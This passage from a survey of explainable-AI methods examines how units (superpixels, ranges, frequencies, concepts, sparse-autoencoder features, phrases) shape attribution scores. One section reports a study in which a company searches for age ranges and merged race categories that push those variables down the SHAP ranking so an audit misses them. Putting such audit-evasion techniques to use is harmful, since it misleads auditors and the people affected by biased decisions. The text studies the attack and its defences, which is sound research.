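Sokol and Flach argue that the choice of units and replacements determines which question an explanation answers, and that many explainers use default choices whose assumptions go unexamined. For example, software that removes part of an image has to fill the gap with something, and the fill is also evidence for the classifier.

They illustrate this with a photograph of a husky, which a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They divide the photograph into 11 superpixels and hide all but one.

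| What covers the ten hidden superpixels | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 84% |
| Each superpixel's average colour | 78% |
| A different random colour for each | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

With average colours, the picture is a blurred mosaic of the original, and the classifier still recognises the dog. Random colours destroy the shading but preserve the outlines of the patches, which partly follow the outline of the animal. Black removes both the shading and the outlines. Someone who relied on average colours might conclude that the ten patches hardly mattered, when the method had failed to hide them.

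To see whether this was typical, Sokol and Flach covered random sets of superpixels in many photographs, choosing the covering colour in 11 different ways. They measured how much the Inception v3 network's probability for its original top class changed. Filling each superpixel with its average colour consistently changed the predictions least, and the other ten methods differed little from one another. The gap widened as the number of superpixels rose from 5 to 40, because smaller patches are more uniform in colour and so closer to their average. On this evidence, LIME's default settings are a bad combination, since they use average colours with around a hundred superpixels.

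A single fixed colour works better on average, but it can fail on a particular picture. White performs about as well as black across the test, yet white patches would hide little in a snowy scene. Blue patches might affect the classifier's output as sky or water would. Sokol and Flach think no colour is neutral for every image, and recommend checking the replacement colour for each task and sometimes for each picture.

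They also question the wolf and husky study, because snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow. This is a good reason to worry that LIME could miss a dependence on snow, but a weaker reason to doubt the study's result. The explanations did help most students identify the snow, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe their hidden patches as greyed out.

Patch boundaries also matter. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel and hiding it darkens the shape, that superpixel gets a score of 1. Each additional superpixel containing part of the shape roughly halves the scores. If LIME counts all altered copies equally, four superpixels that each contain part of the shape get 1/8 each, a total of only 1/2, although the detector needs all four. Quickshift draws boundaries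 using only colour and position, so it may well split an object that matters to the classifier. Sokol and Flach suggest merging patches that belong to the same object, or letting users draw the regions themselves, which is hard to do for thousands of images.

### Ranges of a number

Numerical variables are more awkward to turn into switches. Suppose a food product contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g, and the analyst divides sugar content into three ranges, with cuts at 40 g and 80 g. The switch is on if a product falls between the cuts, like the one being explained, and off otherwise. Products with 10 g and 95 g are both "off", so they look identical. To turn "off" back into an amount of sugar, the method picks one of the other two ranges at random and draws a value from it.

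Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME's software, by default, cuts every continuous variable at its quartiles, so that each range contains a quarter of the data. The cuts depend only on how the values are distributed, so they may not fall where the classifier's predictions change, and the ranges may mean nothing to a reader.

Sokol and Flach found that when a linear model is fitted to such switches, its coefficients depend on how many sampled points share a range with the explained case and on the average prediction for those points. With a single variable, the score is the average prediction inside the range minus the average outside it. Suppose the classifier's probability that a product is unhealthy is 0 below 40 g, 0.5 between 40 g and 80 g, and 1 above 80 g. The score for our 70 g product then depends on which other products are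 in the sample.

| 100 sampled products outside the range | Their average probability | Score for "40 to 80 g" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 low in sugar, 50 high | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90 low, 10 high | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| 10 low, 90 high | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The classifier, the product and the ranges are the same in every row, but the score changes sign. Someone could steer the explanation just by choosing the sample. Adding more cuts wouldn't help much, because the method merges every range except the product's own into "off". Sokol and Flach conclude that more than three ranges per variable bring little benefit with this method.

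They propose replacing the linear model with a decision tree, which divides the data by a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is there less than 40 g of sugar?". A tree places its cuts so that the predictions within each region are as similar as possible. In the sugar example, it would cut at 40 g and 80 g and give each of the three ranges its own prediction. It can also represent combinations, such as high sugar content that matters only in drinks.

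In a comparison on four public datasets, trees needed far fewer regions than quartile ranges to separate cases with different outcomes. A tree with 80 regions did better than 441 quartile regions on Boston house prices, and one with 224 did better than 428 on a diabetes dataset. The comparison used true outcomes instead of a classifier's predictions. It shows that trees divide data efficiently, as they are trained to do, but Sokol and Flach left tests with users for later work.

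The proposal can also produce ranges that mean little to people, which supporters of chosen units wanted to avoid. A tree might split age at 41.3 years because the predictions change there, even though readers don't think in those terms. Sokol and Flach want ranges that are both uniform and meaningful to people, but these aims can conflict, and then someone has to decide which matters more. A tree's most natural explanation is also a rule ("between 40 g and 80 g, so 0.5") rather than a set of scores that add up to the prediction.

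### Choosing units to hide something

The main objection to chosen units is that the person choosing may not be on the reader's side. Hwang and colleagues, whose 12 age ranges moved age from first to fifth place in one person's explanation, describe how a lender could exploit this. They imagine an applicant, Ann, whom a classifier wrongly rejects for a loan. Ann is 30, which is unusually young in the lender's data, so her exact age gets a high score. If the lender records her only as "under 50", she looks like most other applicants, and the score shrinks. (For the real person whose age fell to fifth place, the paper gives the original weight as 0.99 in a caption and −0.59 in the text, so the change in rank is more reliable than the change in weight.)

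The researchers used two sets of survey records from Virginia in 2018. They used the first, which has 46,144 people and eight variables, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used the second, which has 25,524 people and 16 variables, to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and they used SHAP to explain its predictions.

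In their first experiments, they changed how the data recorded age or race and trained a new classifier each time. They divided age into ranges of equal width or ranges with equal numbers of people. Age had low importance scores when there were only a few ranges, and its importance rose as the ranges became narrower. For some people its rank shifted by as many as 20 places, which is possible with eight variables only because each category of a variable such as occupation had its own column. When age had been the most important variable, it often fell by three to five places. These results don't establish manipulation, because a classifier trained on broad age ranges has less information about age.

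The choice is different for race because its categories have no natural order. The researchers began with White, Black, Asian and Other, then tried setting one group against everyone else and merging the four groups into two or three. All the one-against-the-rest codings lowered the average score for race. Because this kind of coding can credit the same fact twice, they had to add up the scores of the separate columns to get a total for race. For example, a medical model might give one score to "smoker: no" being true and another to "smoker: yes" being false.

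The second round of experiments simulated a company's attack on an audit of its classifier, which relies on age. The auditor receives the prepared data and can query the classifier, but can't change how the data records anything. The company keeps the classifier fixed and looks for age ranges that push age as far down the SHAP ranking as possible. The researchers searched for these ranges with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. The search adjusted the boundaries of the ranges between ages 17 and 94 over 300 rounds.

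In most cases, the search lowered age's rank further than equal-width ranges did, but its advantage over the original coding shrank as the number of ranges grew. For race, the researchers tried combinations of groups by hand. Merging White and Black people into one category brought race's importance close to zero on the insurance data. The researchers suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that the merger diluted it.

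When the company does this, fidelity falls. Hwang and colleagues define fidelity as the share of people for whom the scores add up to the classifier's original decision. With two age ranges, fidelity was 88.6% on the income data, so the scores added up to a different decision from the classifier's for about one person in nine. With seven ranges, it was 94.6%. On the insurance data, the same change raised it from 94.4% to 97.4%. The race codings lowered fidelity much less, and it stayed at or above 98% on both datasets. The paper is inconsistent about whether the optimised age ranges had lower fidelity than equal-width ranges or were required to match them.

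High fidelity is weak reassurance because it measures only whether the total falls on the right side of the threshold. An explanation could have high fidelity and still attribute age's share to occupation. An auditor who relied on fidelity would be unlikely to notice the merged race categories.

The paper also describes the attack inconsistently. In the experimental set-up, the classifier is trained on the original data and then held fixed, but in the mathematical account it is trained on the altered data. The claim that one classifier can receive two different explanations depends on the experimental version.

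Patel's study shows what happens when the classifier really is fixed. Patel trained a random forest on 1994 US census data, froze it, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range. With three ranges of equal width, every age below 41.3 became 29.2. Patel proves that KernelSHAP's scores are then exactly those of the unchanged classifier for a person with the altered age, compared with other people whose ages were altered in the same way, so an 18-year-old gets the explanation of a 29-year-old. The manipulation therefore changes the facts given to the classifier, which an auditor could detect by comparing the prepared data with the original records.

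Patel explained predictions for 120 people under six ways of dividing age, and compared the changes in the explanations with the random variation from running the same method twice. SHAP's scores for age changed by more than this variation in all six conditions. Depending on the condition, the score for age changed greatly for 45% to 94% of people while their predicted class stayed the same. LIME's raw scores changed by more than its own variation in only two conditions, but this is little evidence in its favour because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run.

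The rankings, however, hardly changed. The typical correlation between the old and new orders was above 0.979, and the top three variables typically stayed the same. Differences in method could explain why this appears to contradict Hwang and colleagues. Patel used standard ranges, kept each categorical variable whole and reported typical cases, while Hwang and colleagues retrained the classifier in some experiments and searched for damaging ranges in others. Together, the studies suggest that routine grouping changes the size of scores more than their order, and that someone who wants to change the order has to search for the right grouping, which a company with something to hide would have a reason to do.

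Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover how a company prepares its data as well as the classifier, and that developers consider the effect on explanations when they choose a coding. They offer no technical defence and do not say which coding an auditor should treat as correct. The second problem is harder, because age in years, age in decades and "over 65" can all be sensible units for different readers.

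Supporters of chosen units can reply that the attack works because the company chooses the units, and that the auditor should choose them instead. An auditor with access to the original records could set the age ranges independently, or require scores under several sets of ranges and look for large differences. Requiring explanations to use the model's own inputs would rule out changes made after training, but a company that expected an audit could make broad age ranges the model's own inputs by training its classifier on them from the start.

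## The case for frequencies, concepts and learned features

Sometimes a model's inputs can't be grouped into units that mean anything to a reader. The sepia tint of a "retro" photograph was one case, and sound is a harder one. One second of telephone-quality speech is a list of 8,000 air-pressure readings. A single reading means nothing to a listener, and neither does a run of 50, because pitch depends on how often a pattern repeats.

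Frequencies are the natural way to describe such a recording, but a classifier trained on raw sound never receives them as inputs. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) found a way to score frequencies anyway, without retraining the classifier or changing its predictions.

### A transform and its inverse

The method needs a transform $T$, which rewrites the input in other variables, and an inverse $T^{-1}$, which turns those variables back into the input. Placed in front of the model, the two cancel:

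$$f(x) = f\bigl(T^{-1}(T(x))\bigr).$$

Every output stays the same, but the network now has an extra layer that holds the new variables. An attribution method can score that layer as if it were the input. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a virtual inspection layer. Age ranges would not work here because nobody can recover a person's exact age from "under 41".

For sound, they use the discrete Fourier transform, which describes $N$ readings as a sum of $N$ regular waves. Wave $k$ has an amplitude $r_k$ and a phase $\varphi_k$, which fixes where in its cycle it starts. To reading $n$ it adds

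$$z_{kn} = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right),$$

and the waves together add up to the reading, $\sum_k z_{kn} = x_n$. Suppose LRP has already given each reading a score $R_n$. One more step of the same rule splits that score among the waves in proportion to what they added, so the score of frequency $k$ is

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{z_{kn}}{x_n}\, R_n.$$

Adding up the scores of all the frequencies gives

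$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n} \sum_k z_{kn} = \sum_n R_n,$$

so the total is conserved. Sound waves cross zero constantly, and dividing by a reading near zero looks dangerous. The usual LRP rules avoid most of the trouble because they give each reading a score proportional to its own value, which keeps the ratio $R_n / x_n$ moderate.

### Tones, voices and background noise

To test the method on a problem with a known answer, Vielhaben and colleagues mixed sine waves into signals of 2,560 readings and trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies each signal contained. The network was right 99.9% of the time. The scores for individual readings were spread almost evenly over the signal, so they did not explain its decisions. After the extra step, the frequencies that defined the right answer received 94% of the positive score on average. With heavy noise in the signals,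 this fell to 80%, and most of the difference went to frequencies above the range of the sine waves.

Sensitivity analysis reached only 51% and 46%. Because the network was nearly linear, integrated gradients did exactly as well as LRP, so the improvement came from the choice of variables rather than from LRP in particular.

Speech changes from moment to moment, so a listener may want to know which frequencies mattered and when. The short-time Fourier transform provides both by cutting the signal into windows and transforming each separately. Shorter windows give more precision in time but less in frequency. With windows a tenth of the signal's length, the share on the right frequencies fell from 94% to 36%.

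The researchers then examined a classifier that predicts a speaker's sex from raw recordings of spoken digits, with 92% accuracy. In one recording of a female voice, the scores for individual readings were highest where the recording was loud. The frequency scores peaked between 180 and 200 Hz, a typical fundamental frequency for a woman's voice, and at multiples of that range, where the voice's harmonics lie. People hear the fundamental frequency as pitch, and the harmonics are weaker frequencies at whole-number multiples of it.

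Averages over 3,000 test recordings gave a similar picture. They also showed that a second classifier, trained on frequencies from the start, worked differently.

| Speakers | Usual fundamental | Highest-scoring bands, trained on raw sound | Highest-scoring bands, trained on frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 165–255 Hz | 182–255 and 392–487 Hz | 18–20 and 157–253 Hz |
| Male | 85–155 Hz | 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz | 83–160 Hz, and a few narrow bands up to 436 Hz |

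The second classifier was more accurate (98%), but for female speakers it also used a band at 18 to 20 Hz, which contains only noise. Nobody could have compared the two classifiers this way in terms of their own inputs, because one takes readings and the other takes frequencies.

Frequency scores can also expose shortcuts. Vielhaben and colleagues added background noise to recordings of the word "zero" and to no other digit. A classifier trained on these recordings labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the speaker had said. The only clue in the time scores was some weight on the silence before and after the word, whereas nearly all the weight in the frequency scores was below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

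They report another shortcut in a heartbeat classifier. For 44.3% of test beats, the highest score went to frequency zero, the average level of the signal, which cardiologists don't use. This finding is less secure than the one from the noise experiment, where the researchers had planted the shortcut and confirmed it by counting decisions. Here they had only the scores. Storing data on a shifted scale changes the average level, and Kindermans and colleagues showed that such a shift can alter scores without changing decisions.

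Whether frequency scores are more faithful than time scores is also unclear. Vielhaben and colleagues rebuilt digit recordings from silence, adding the highest-scoring time points or frequencies first, and tracked the classifier's confidence in the right digit. Time points did better with LRP (0.73 against 0.66 for frequencies), but frequencies did better with integrated gradients (0.60 against 0.34). They warn against reading much into such comparisons, because removing time points damages a recording differently from removing frequencies.

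### Two pixels, three vocabularies

Attribution scores depend on the choice of input variables even in a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a classifier takes two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and computes $f = 3a + b$. If both pixels equal 1, the output is 4, of which $a$ contributes 3 and $b$ contributes 1.

We can also describe the same picture by its total brightness $s = a + b$ and its contrast $d = a - b$. Apart from a scaling factor, $(s, d)$ is the Fourier transform of $(a, b)$. Since $a = (s + d)/2$ and $b = (s - d)/2$, the classifier becomes $f = 2s + d$. A third option is to use pixel $b$ and the total $s$.

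| Variables | The classifier in those variables | Values | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | $3a + b$ | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| $s$ and $d$ | $2s + d$ | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| $s$ and $b$ | $3s - 2b$ | 2 and 1 | 6 and −2 |

The function, the picture and the total of 4 are the same in every row. In the second row, brightness gets all the credit. The classifier also responds to contrast, but this picture's contrast is zero, the same as the baseline, so contrast adds nothing.

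Pixel $b$ scores +1 in the first row but −2 in the third, although its value is the same. Raising $b$ leaves $a$ unchanged in the first row, but in the third row the total stays fixed, so raising $b$ means lowering $a$, which has three times the weight. A variable's score therefore depends on which other variables are used with it.

We could go further and define a variable $u = 3a + b$, which would get the whole score in every picture. The explanation would be exact and as short as possible, but the reader would learn nothing from it. Getting a few large scores with a new set of variables is therefore not evidence that the set is a good one. The choice of variables needs outside justification, such as what is known about voices.

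In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) treat the choice of input variables as part of the question and warn that a bad choice gives clean-looking maps that mislead. Their version of integrated gradients works with any invertible, differentiable transform, and its scores still add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

One of the models they studied estimates heart rate from a light sensor in a wristband. For an estimate that was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the scores fell on the true heart rate and on twice that frequency. For one that was off by 26.78, they fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. A user could therefore learn to distrust the second kind of estimate.

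Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, compared with 10.13 for the top 3% of time points. The comparison favors frequencies, because a steady pulse has its energy concentrated in a few frequencies but spread over all the time points. Deleting the top frequencies therefore removes much more of the signal.

A test within a single vocabulary is easier to interpret. Kechris and colleagues studied a seizure detector by separating brain recordings into statistically independent sources. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, while keeping only a random source changed it by 0.44.

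### Wavelets and masks

A Fourier wave runs through the whole signal, whereas a wavelet is a short ripple, so in a photograph the strength of one wavelet measures detail of a certain size at a certain place. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, scored wavelets by weakening random sets of them, rebuilding the picture and recording how the model's output varied. For a photograph of a fox, a pixel heatmap marked the ear and a hind leg. The wavelet scores separated the ear's fur (details of 1 to 2 pixels) from its shape (2 to 4 pixels). For the leg, only the overall shape counted (4 to 8 pixels).

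They tested how well the scores of a set of units predicted the drop in output when those units were removed. On the VGG16 network, the correlation was 0.197 for wavelets and 0.137 for the best pixel method. When they mapped the wavelet scores back onto pixel positions, the correlation fell to 0.016. All these correlations are weak, and on another network, MobileNet, two pixel methods did better than wavelets.

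A later method is much faster because it computes slopes through the inverse wavelet transform. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) applied it to photographs, sounds and three-dimensional medical images in *One Wave To Explain Them All*. On 1,000 photographs, adding the highest-scoring units first gave an average confidence of 0.447, compared with 0.113 for ordinary integrated gradients. Removing them first gave 0.049 against 0.113, where lower is better. On sounds, the wavelet method did better when units were added (0.436 against 0.267) but much worse when they were removed (0.260 against 0.047). Wavelets don't apply to text, where the inputs are symbols rather than measurements.

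Another approach is to find a small part of the signal that is enough for the decision. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, September 2026) presents XACT. This method multiplies each time-frequency coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, turns the result back into sound and runs the classifier on it. It adjusts these numbers, which form the mask, to keep the prediction close to the original while making the mask as small and smooth as possible. An optional penalty discourages the mask from covering near-silent regions. The mask values don't add up to the prediction, so they are not a decomposition of it.

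Frehr and colleagues tested XACT on artificial telephone keypad tones, each a pair of frequencies hidden among up to four irrelevant ones. On average, 97.0% of XACT's top two units were correct, against 93.3% for FreqRISE, which averages over thousands of random masks, and 83.6% for LRP with an inspection layer. On recordings of spoken digits and of brain activity during sleep, no method was best on every measure. FreqRISE got the best results for adding and removing units. On the sleep recordings, however, its selected units raised the average probability of the right class to 0.95, although the model was right only 80% of the time on the full recordings. The selection is unlikely to be a faithful account of the model because it makes the model look better than it is.

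Frehr and colleagues also built inspection layers for wavelets. The continuous wavelet transform produces far more coefficients than there were readings, so it has many possible inverses. In the simplest case, a transform lists one pixel twice. The inverse could use the first copy, the second, or their average, and the pixel's score would go to whichever copy or copies it used. The choice of inverse changes the scores but not the function. Frehr and colleagues chose a standard inverse, the pseudo-inverse.

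### Concepts as directions inside the network

Frequencies and wavelets come from signal processing, and neither has a coefficient that represents a concept such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that a model works in a space of pixels and neuron activations while people think in a space of concepts, and that explaining the model means translating from one to the other. They don't require the translation to be complete.

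Their method starts with examples. To define "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations in one hidden layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, becomes the concept activation vector. The next step measures how the output for "zebra", $h$, changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

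$$S(x) = \nabla h \cdot v.$$

If the layer had two neurons, with slopes of 2 and −1, and "striped" were the direction (0.6, 0.8), the result would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripes would raise the score for "zebra". The final figure is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

A random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from one half. In one layer of a well-known image network, "dotted" appeared to matter for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed. The method also linked "female" to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

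It was useful for examining a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate. The scores showed that it was responding at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

Kim and colleagues also tested pixel heatmaps on people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of which were wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to determine whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers who saw the heatmaps identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The concept scores tracked the right answer closely, but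 the researchers had supplied "picture" and "caption" as the two candidates, and the workers never saw those scores. The experiment is strong evidence against those heatmaps, but it doesn't show how well people would do with concepts.

The fraction also depends only on the sign of $S(x)$. If every zebra picture had a tiny positive $S(x)$, "striped" would still get the maximum score of 1. A concept gets no score if nobody thinks to test it, which is the old objection to human-chosen units.

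*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) scores units that the network already has. Olah and colleagues doubt that pixels should be the main unit of attribution, because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, changes with brightness and contrast, and is far removed from a class like "Labrador retriever". A hidden layer of an image network contains hundreds of detectors, and the network applies each one at every position in the picture. Olah and colleagues score a detector by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. A detector of floppy ears scored highly for "Labrador retriever".

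They admit that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, but argue that a detector doesn't have to be flawless to be worth thinking about. They add that attribution is more reliable from late layers than from pixels, because fewer non-linear steps separate a late layer from the output.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Neurons with mixed meanings led researchers to look for better units in the same activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

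$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Researchers call each direction $d_j$ a feature, and the coefficient $z_j$ measures how active it is. The autoencoder is trained to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while leaving most coefficients at zero. Ideally, cats and cars would each have their own feature.

The Fourier transform rebuilds its input exactly, but a dictionary doesn't. Something is left over, $e = h - \hat{h}$. If the rest of the network multiplies the activations by weights $w$, the output splits into

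$$w \cdot h = w \cdot b + \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot e,$$

and the last term belongs to no feature. It can be large even when the reconstruction looks good. Take activations of (3, 4), a reconstruction of (3, 3) and weights of (1, 5). The error is 4% by the usual squared measure. But the output is 23, and the reconstruction accounts for only 18 of it, so 22% of the output is missing.

The remainder also complicates experiments. If someone replaces the activations with a reconstruction in which one feature is switched off, the output changes because both the feature and the remainder are missing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, recommends adding only the intended change to the original activations, which keeps $e$ in place. The review notes that even then, a successful edit shows the effect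 of the edit but doesn't prove that the unedited model used the feature in that way.

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard measure of reconstruction can hide how much a dictionary leaves unexplained. In the middle layers of the language models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in activations lies along a single direction, which comes from a few enormous values and carries little of the content. A dictionary scores highly by reconstructing that direction alone. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of all the variation but left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained.

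The same direction makes the features themselves unstable. To rebuild activations of (10, 0), a dictionary could use one feature, (1, 0), at strength 10, or two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), at strength 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions are exact, and a common training rule that limits only the number of active features does not favor the first. Removing one of the pair breaks the cancellation and does great damage, so the removed feature looks very important.

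Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In five of ten models, between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, on average. Among 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 had none. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use features as units, because the highest-ranked units were mostly accidents of training. (Two Gemma models escaped it, with 87% and 92% of their top features recurring.)

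Delisle and Tan's fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44–68% of features recurred, so two analysts could still explain the same decision with partly different features.

### Do the features help with classification?

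If features match the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to build classifiers from its activations, especially when training examples are scarce or mislabelled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They compared small classifiers trained on selected features with ordinary ones trained on the raw activations. The features gave no consistent advantage, whether the data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

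Features taken from the last token of a text beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text raised the figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could also use the whole text. This helps explain the field's conflicting results, because Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had reported better classification with features but compared them only with classifiers that saw the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the studies also differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain all of the difference in results.

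These experiments test whether features are useful inputs to a new classifier, not whether they are good units for explaining an existing one. A feature might help the new classifier but play no part in the existing model's decision, and one that the model does use might add nothing to what a simple classifier can already extract. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even a perfect set of features might offer only a mild advantage, and they present their study as one piece of evidence about sparse autoencoders rather than a final judgment.

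### Giving a feature a name

A learned feature is a direction with a number, so readers need a description of it in words. Usually another language model reads the texts that activate the feature most and writes a short description. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat this description as a hypothesis that should predict which new texts will activate the feature and which similar ones will not.

Some automatic descriptions of features are wrong or too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that scored 0.989 at separating Italian places from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, described as mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond at all to the French phrase for "living room". A reader who saw "living room" in an explanation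 would think the feature had detected the concept, when it had detected an English phrase.

Olah and colleagues had raised a related worry about using labels to describe what image networks detect. Their network had several floppy-ear detectors, which differed in how droopy or long the ears were and in what surrounded them, and a single label would hide these differences. Some things a network detects may have no name in any language. Olah and colleagues recommend showing example images instead, which loses less information but leaves the reader to work out what the images have in common.

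Defenders of learned features value them mainly for exploration, because an analyst with a dictionary doesn't need to know what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples from their own work. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature for punctuation scored 0.82, which led them to discover that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and in many of those cases the labels were wrong. An ordinary classifier trained on the raw activations also revealed both problems in the data, but the researchers had found them first through the features.

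## The case for groups found from the model's own interactions

In the "not bad" example, deleting "bad" lowers the classifier's score, but if "bad" is the only word in the review, deleting it raises the score. No fixed attribution score for "bad" can describe both effects. Supporters of the fourth position conclude that an explanation should treat "not bad" as a unit if the model does, and that the model's behaviour can reveal which words or pixels it groups together.

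Units that people choose in advance may not match the combinations the model uses. A superpixel boundary can cut through an object, and a sentence can contain two opinions that the model weighs separately. Scores for single tokens have a different weakness because they split a combination's effect among its tokens, which is how "bad" got a Shapley value of zero.

Useful groups are hard to find because even a short review contains a huge number of possible groups. But a 20-word review has only 210 unbroken phrases, so methods for text usually consider only neighbouring words. There are formal measures of whether a group is a real unit, but most of the methods below simply measure how far a group's score differs from the scores of its parts.

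### Splitting every internal state in two

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) presents a way to score any phrase in a text. The method was designed for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the standard networks for text before transformers. An LSTM processes one word at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. It computes the class scores from its state after the last word.

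The method, contextual decomposition, starts with a phrase and splits every internal state into two parts:

$$h = \beta + \gamma.$$

The first part, $\beta$, comes from the phrase alone. The second, $\gamma$, comes from anything involving other words, including their interactions with the phrase. When the network multiplies a state by fixed weights, the method multiplies both parts by the same weights.

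LSTMs also multiply states by each other. They use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes through, and both the gate and the information depend on the text. Suppose a gate has the value 0.5, with 0.4 from the phrase and 0.1 from the other words. It multiplies a value of 2, with 3 from the phrase and −1 from the other words. The product is 1. The phrase's own part is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the remaining −0.2 goes to $\gamma$ because every term in it involves words outside the phrase.

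The network also passes its states through curved functions, where the effect of the phrase depends on what else is present. For a function $\sigma$ and two parts, the method uses

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)\bigr].$$

This is a Shapley value with two units. The first bracket adds the phrase after the other words, and the second adds it before them. When a state has further parts, such as a bias, the method averages over more orders. If $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -1$, the phrase gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. The other words get −0.5, and the two add up to the output of 1.

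At the end, the class score is also a sum of two parts, and the phrase's score is the part that belongs to it. To score another phrase, the analyst repeats the whole procedure. Each split is exact, but the scores of different phrases don't add up to the score of a longer phrase that contains them. In the "not bad" example, a method that isolated each phrase perfectly would therefore reveal the surplus of 6 that the Shapley value splits between the words.

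Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews in which people labelled both phrases and whole reviews. In a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, because the sentence as a whole was a complaint.

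They then looked for film reviews in which a phrase making up one third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Integrated gradients, with word scores summed over each phrase, gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. The researchers also scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it separated positive from negative phrases. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the plain gradient 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

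The comparison assumes that the model agrees with the people who labelled the phrases. It is also based on how a phrase would read by itself, which integrated gradients isn't designed to measure. A negative score for "favorite" is a reasonable description of the word's effect in that complaint.

The negation test bears more directly on groups. Murdoch and colleagues took phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the negated part from the score of the whole phrase. The difference was clearly positive for the first kind of phrase and negative for the second, and both were large compared with other interactions in the data. When leave-one-out scores were used instead, the two kinds overlapped around zero. The clear separation in the first case is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to handle negation as a combination.

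### Growing phrases from words

Contextual decomposition can score any phrase, but someone still has to choose the phrase. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, automated the choice. They extended the scoring rules to image networks and added a search that builds groups from the bottom up:

1. Score each word on its own and put the words in a queue.
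2. Take the highest-scoring groups from the queue and add them to the explanation.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, and rank the longer group by how much its score differs from the shorter group's.
4. Repeat until the explanation covers every word.

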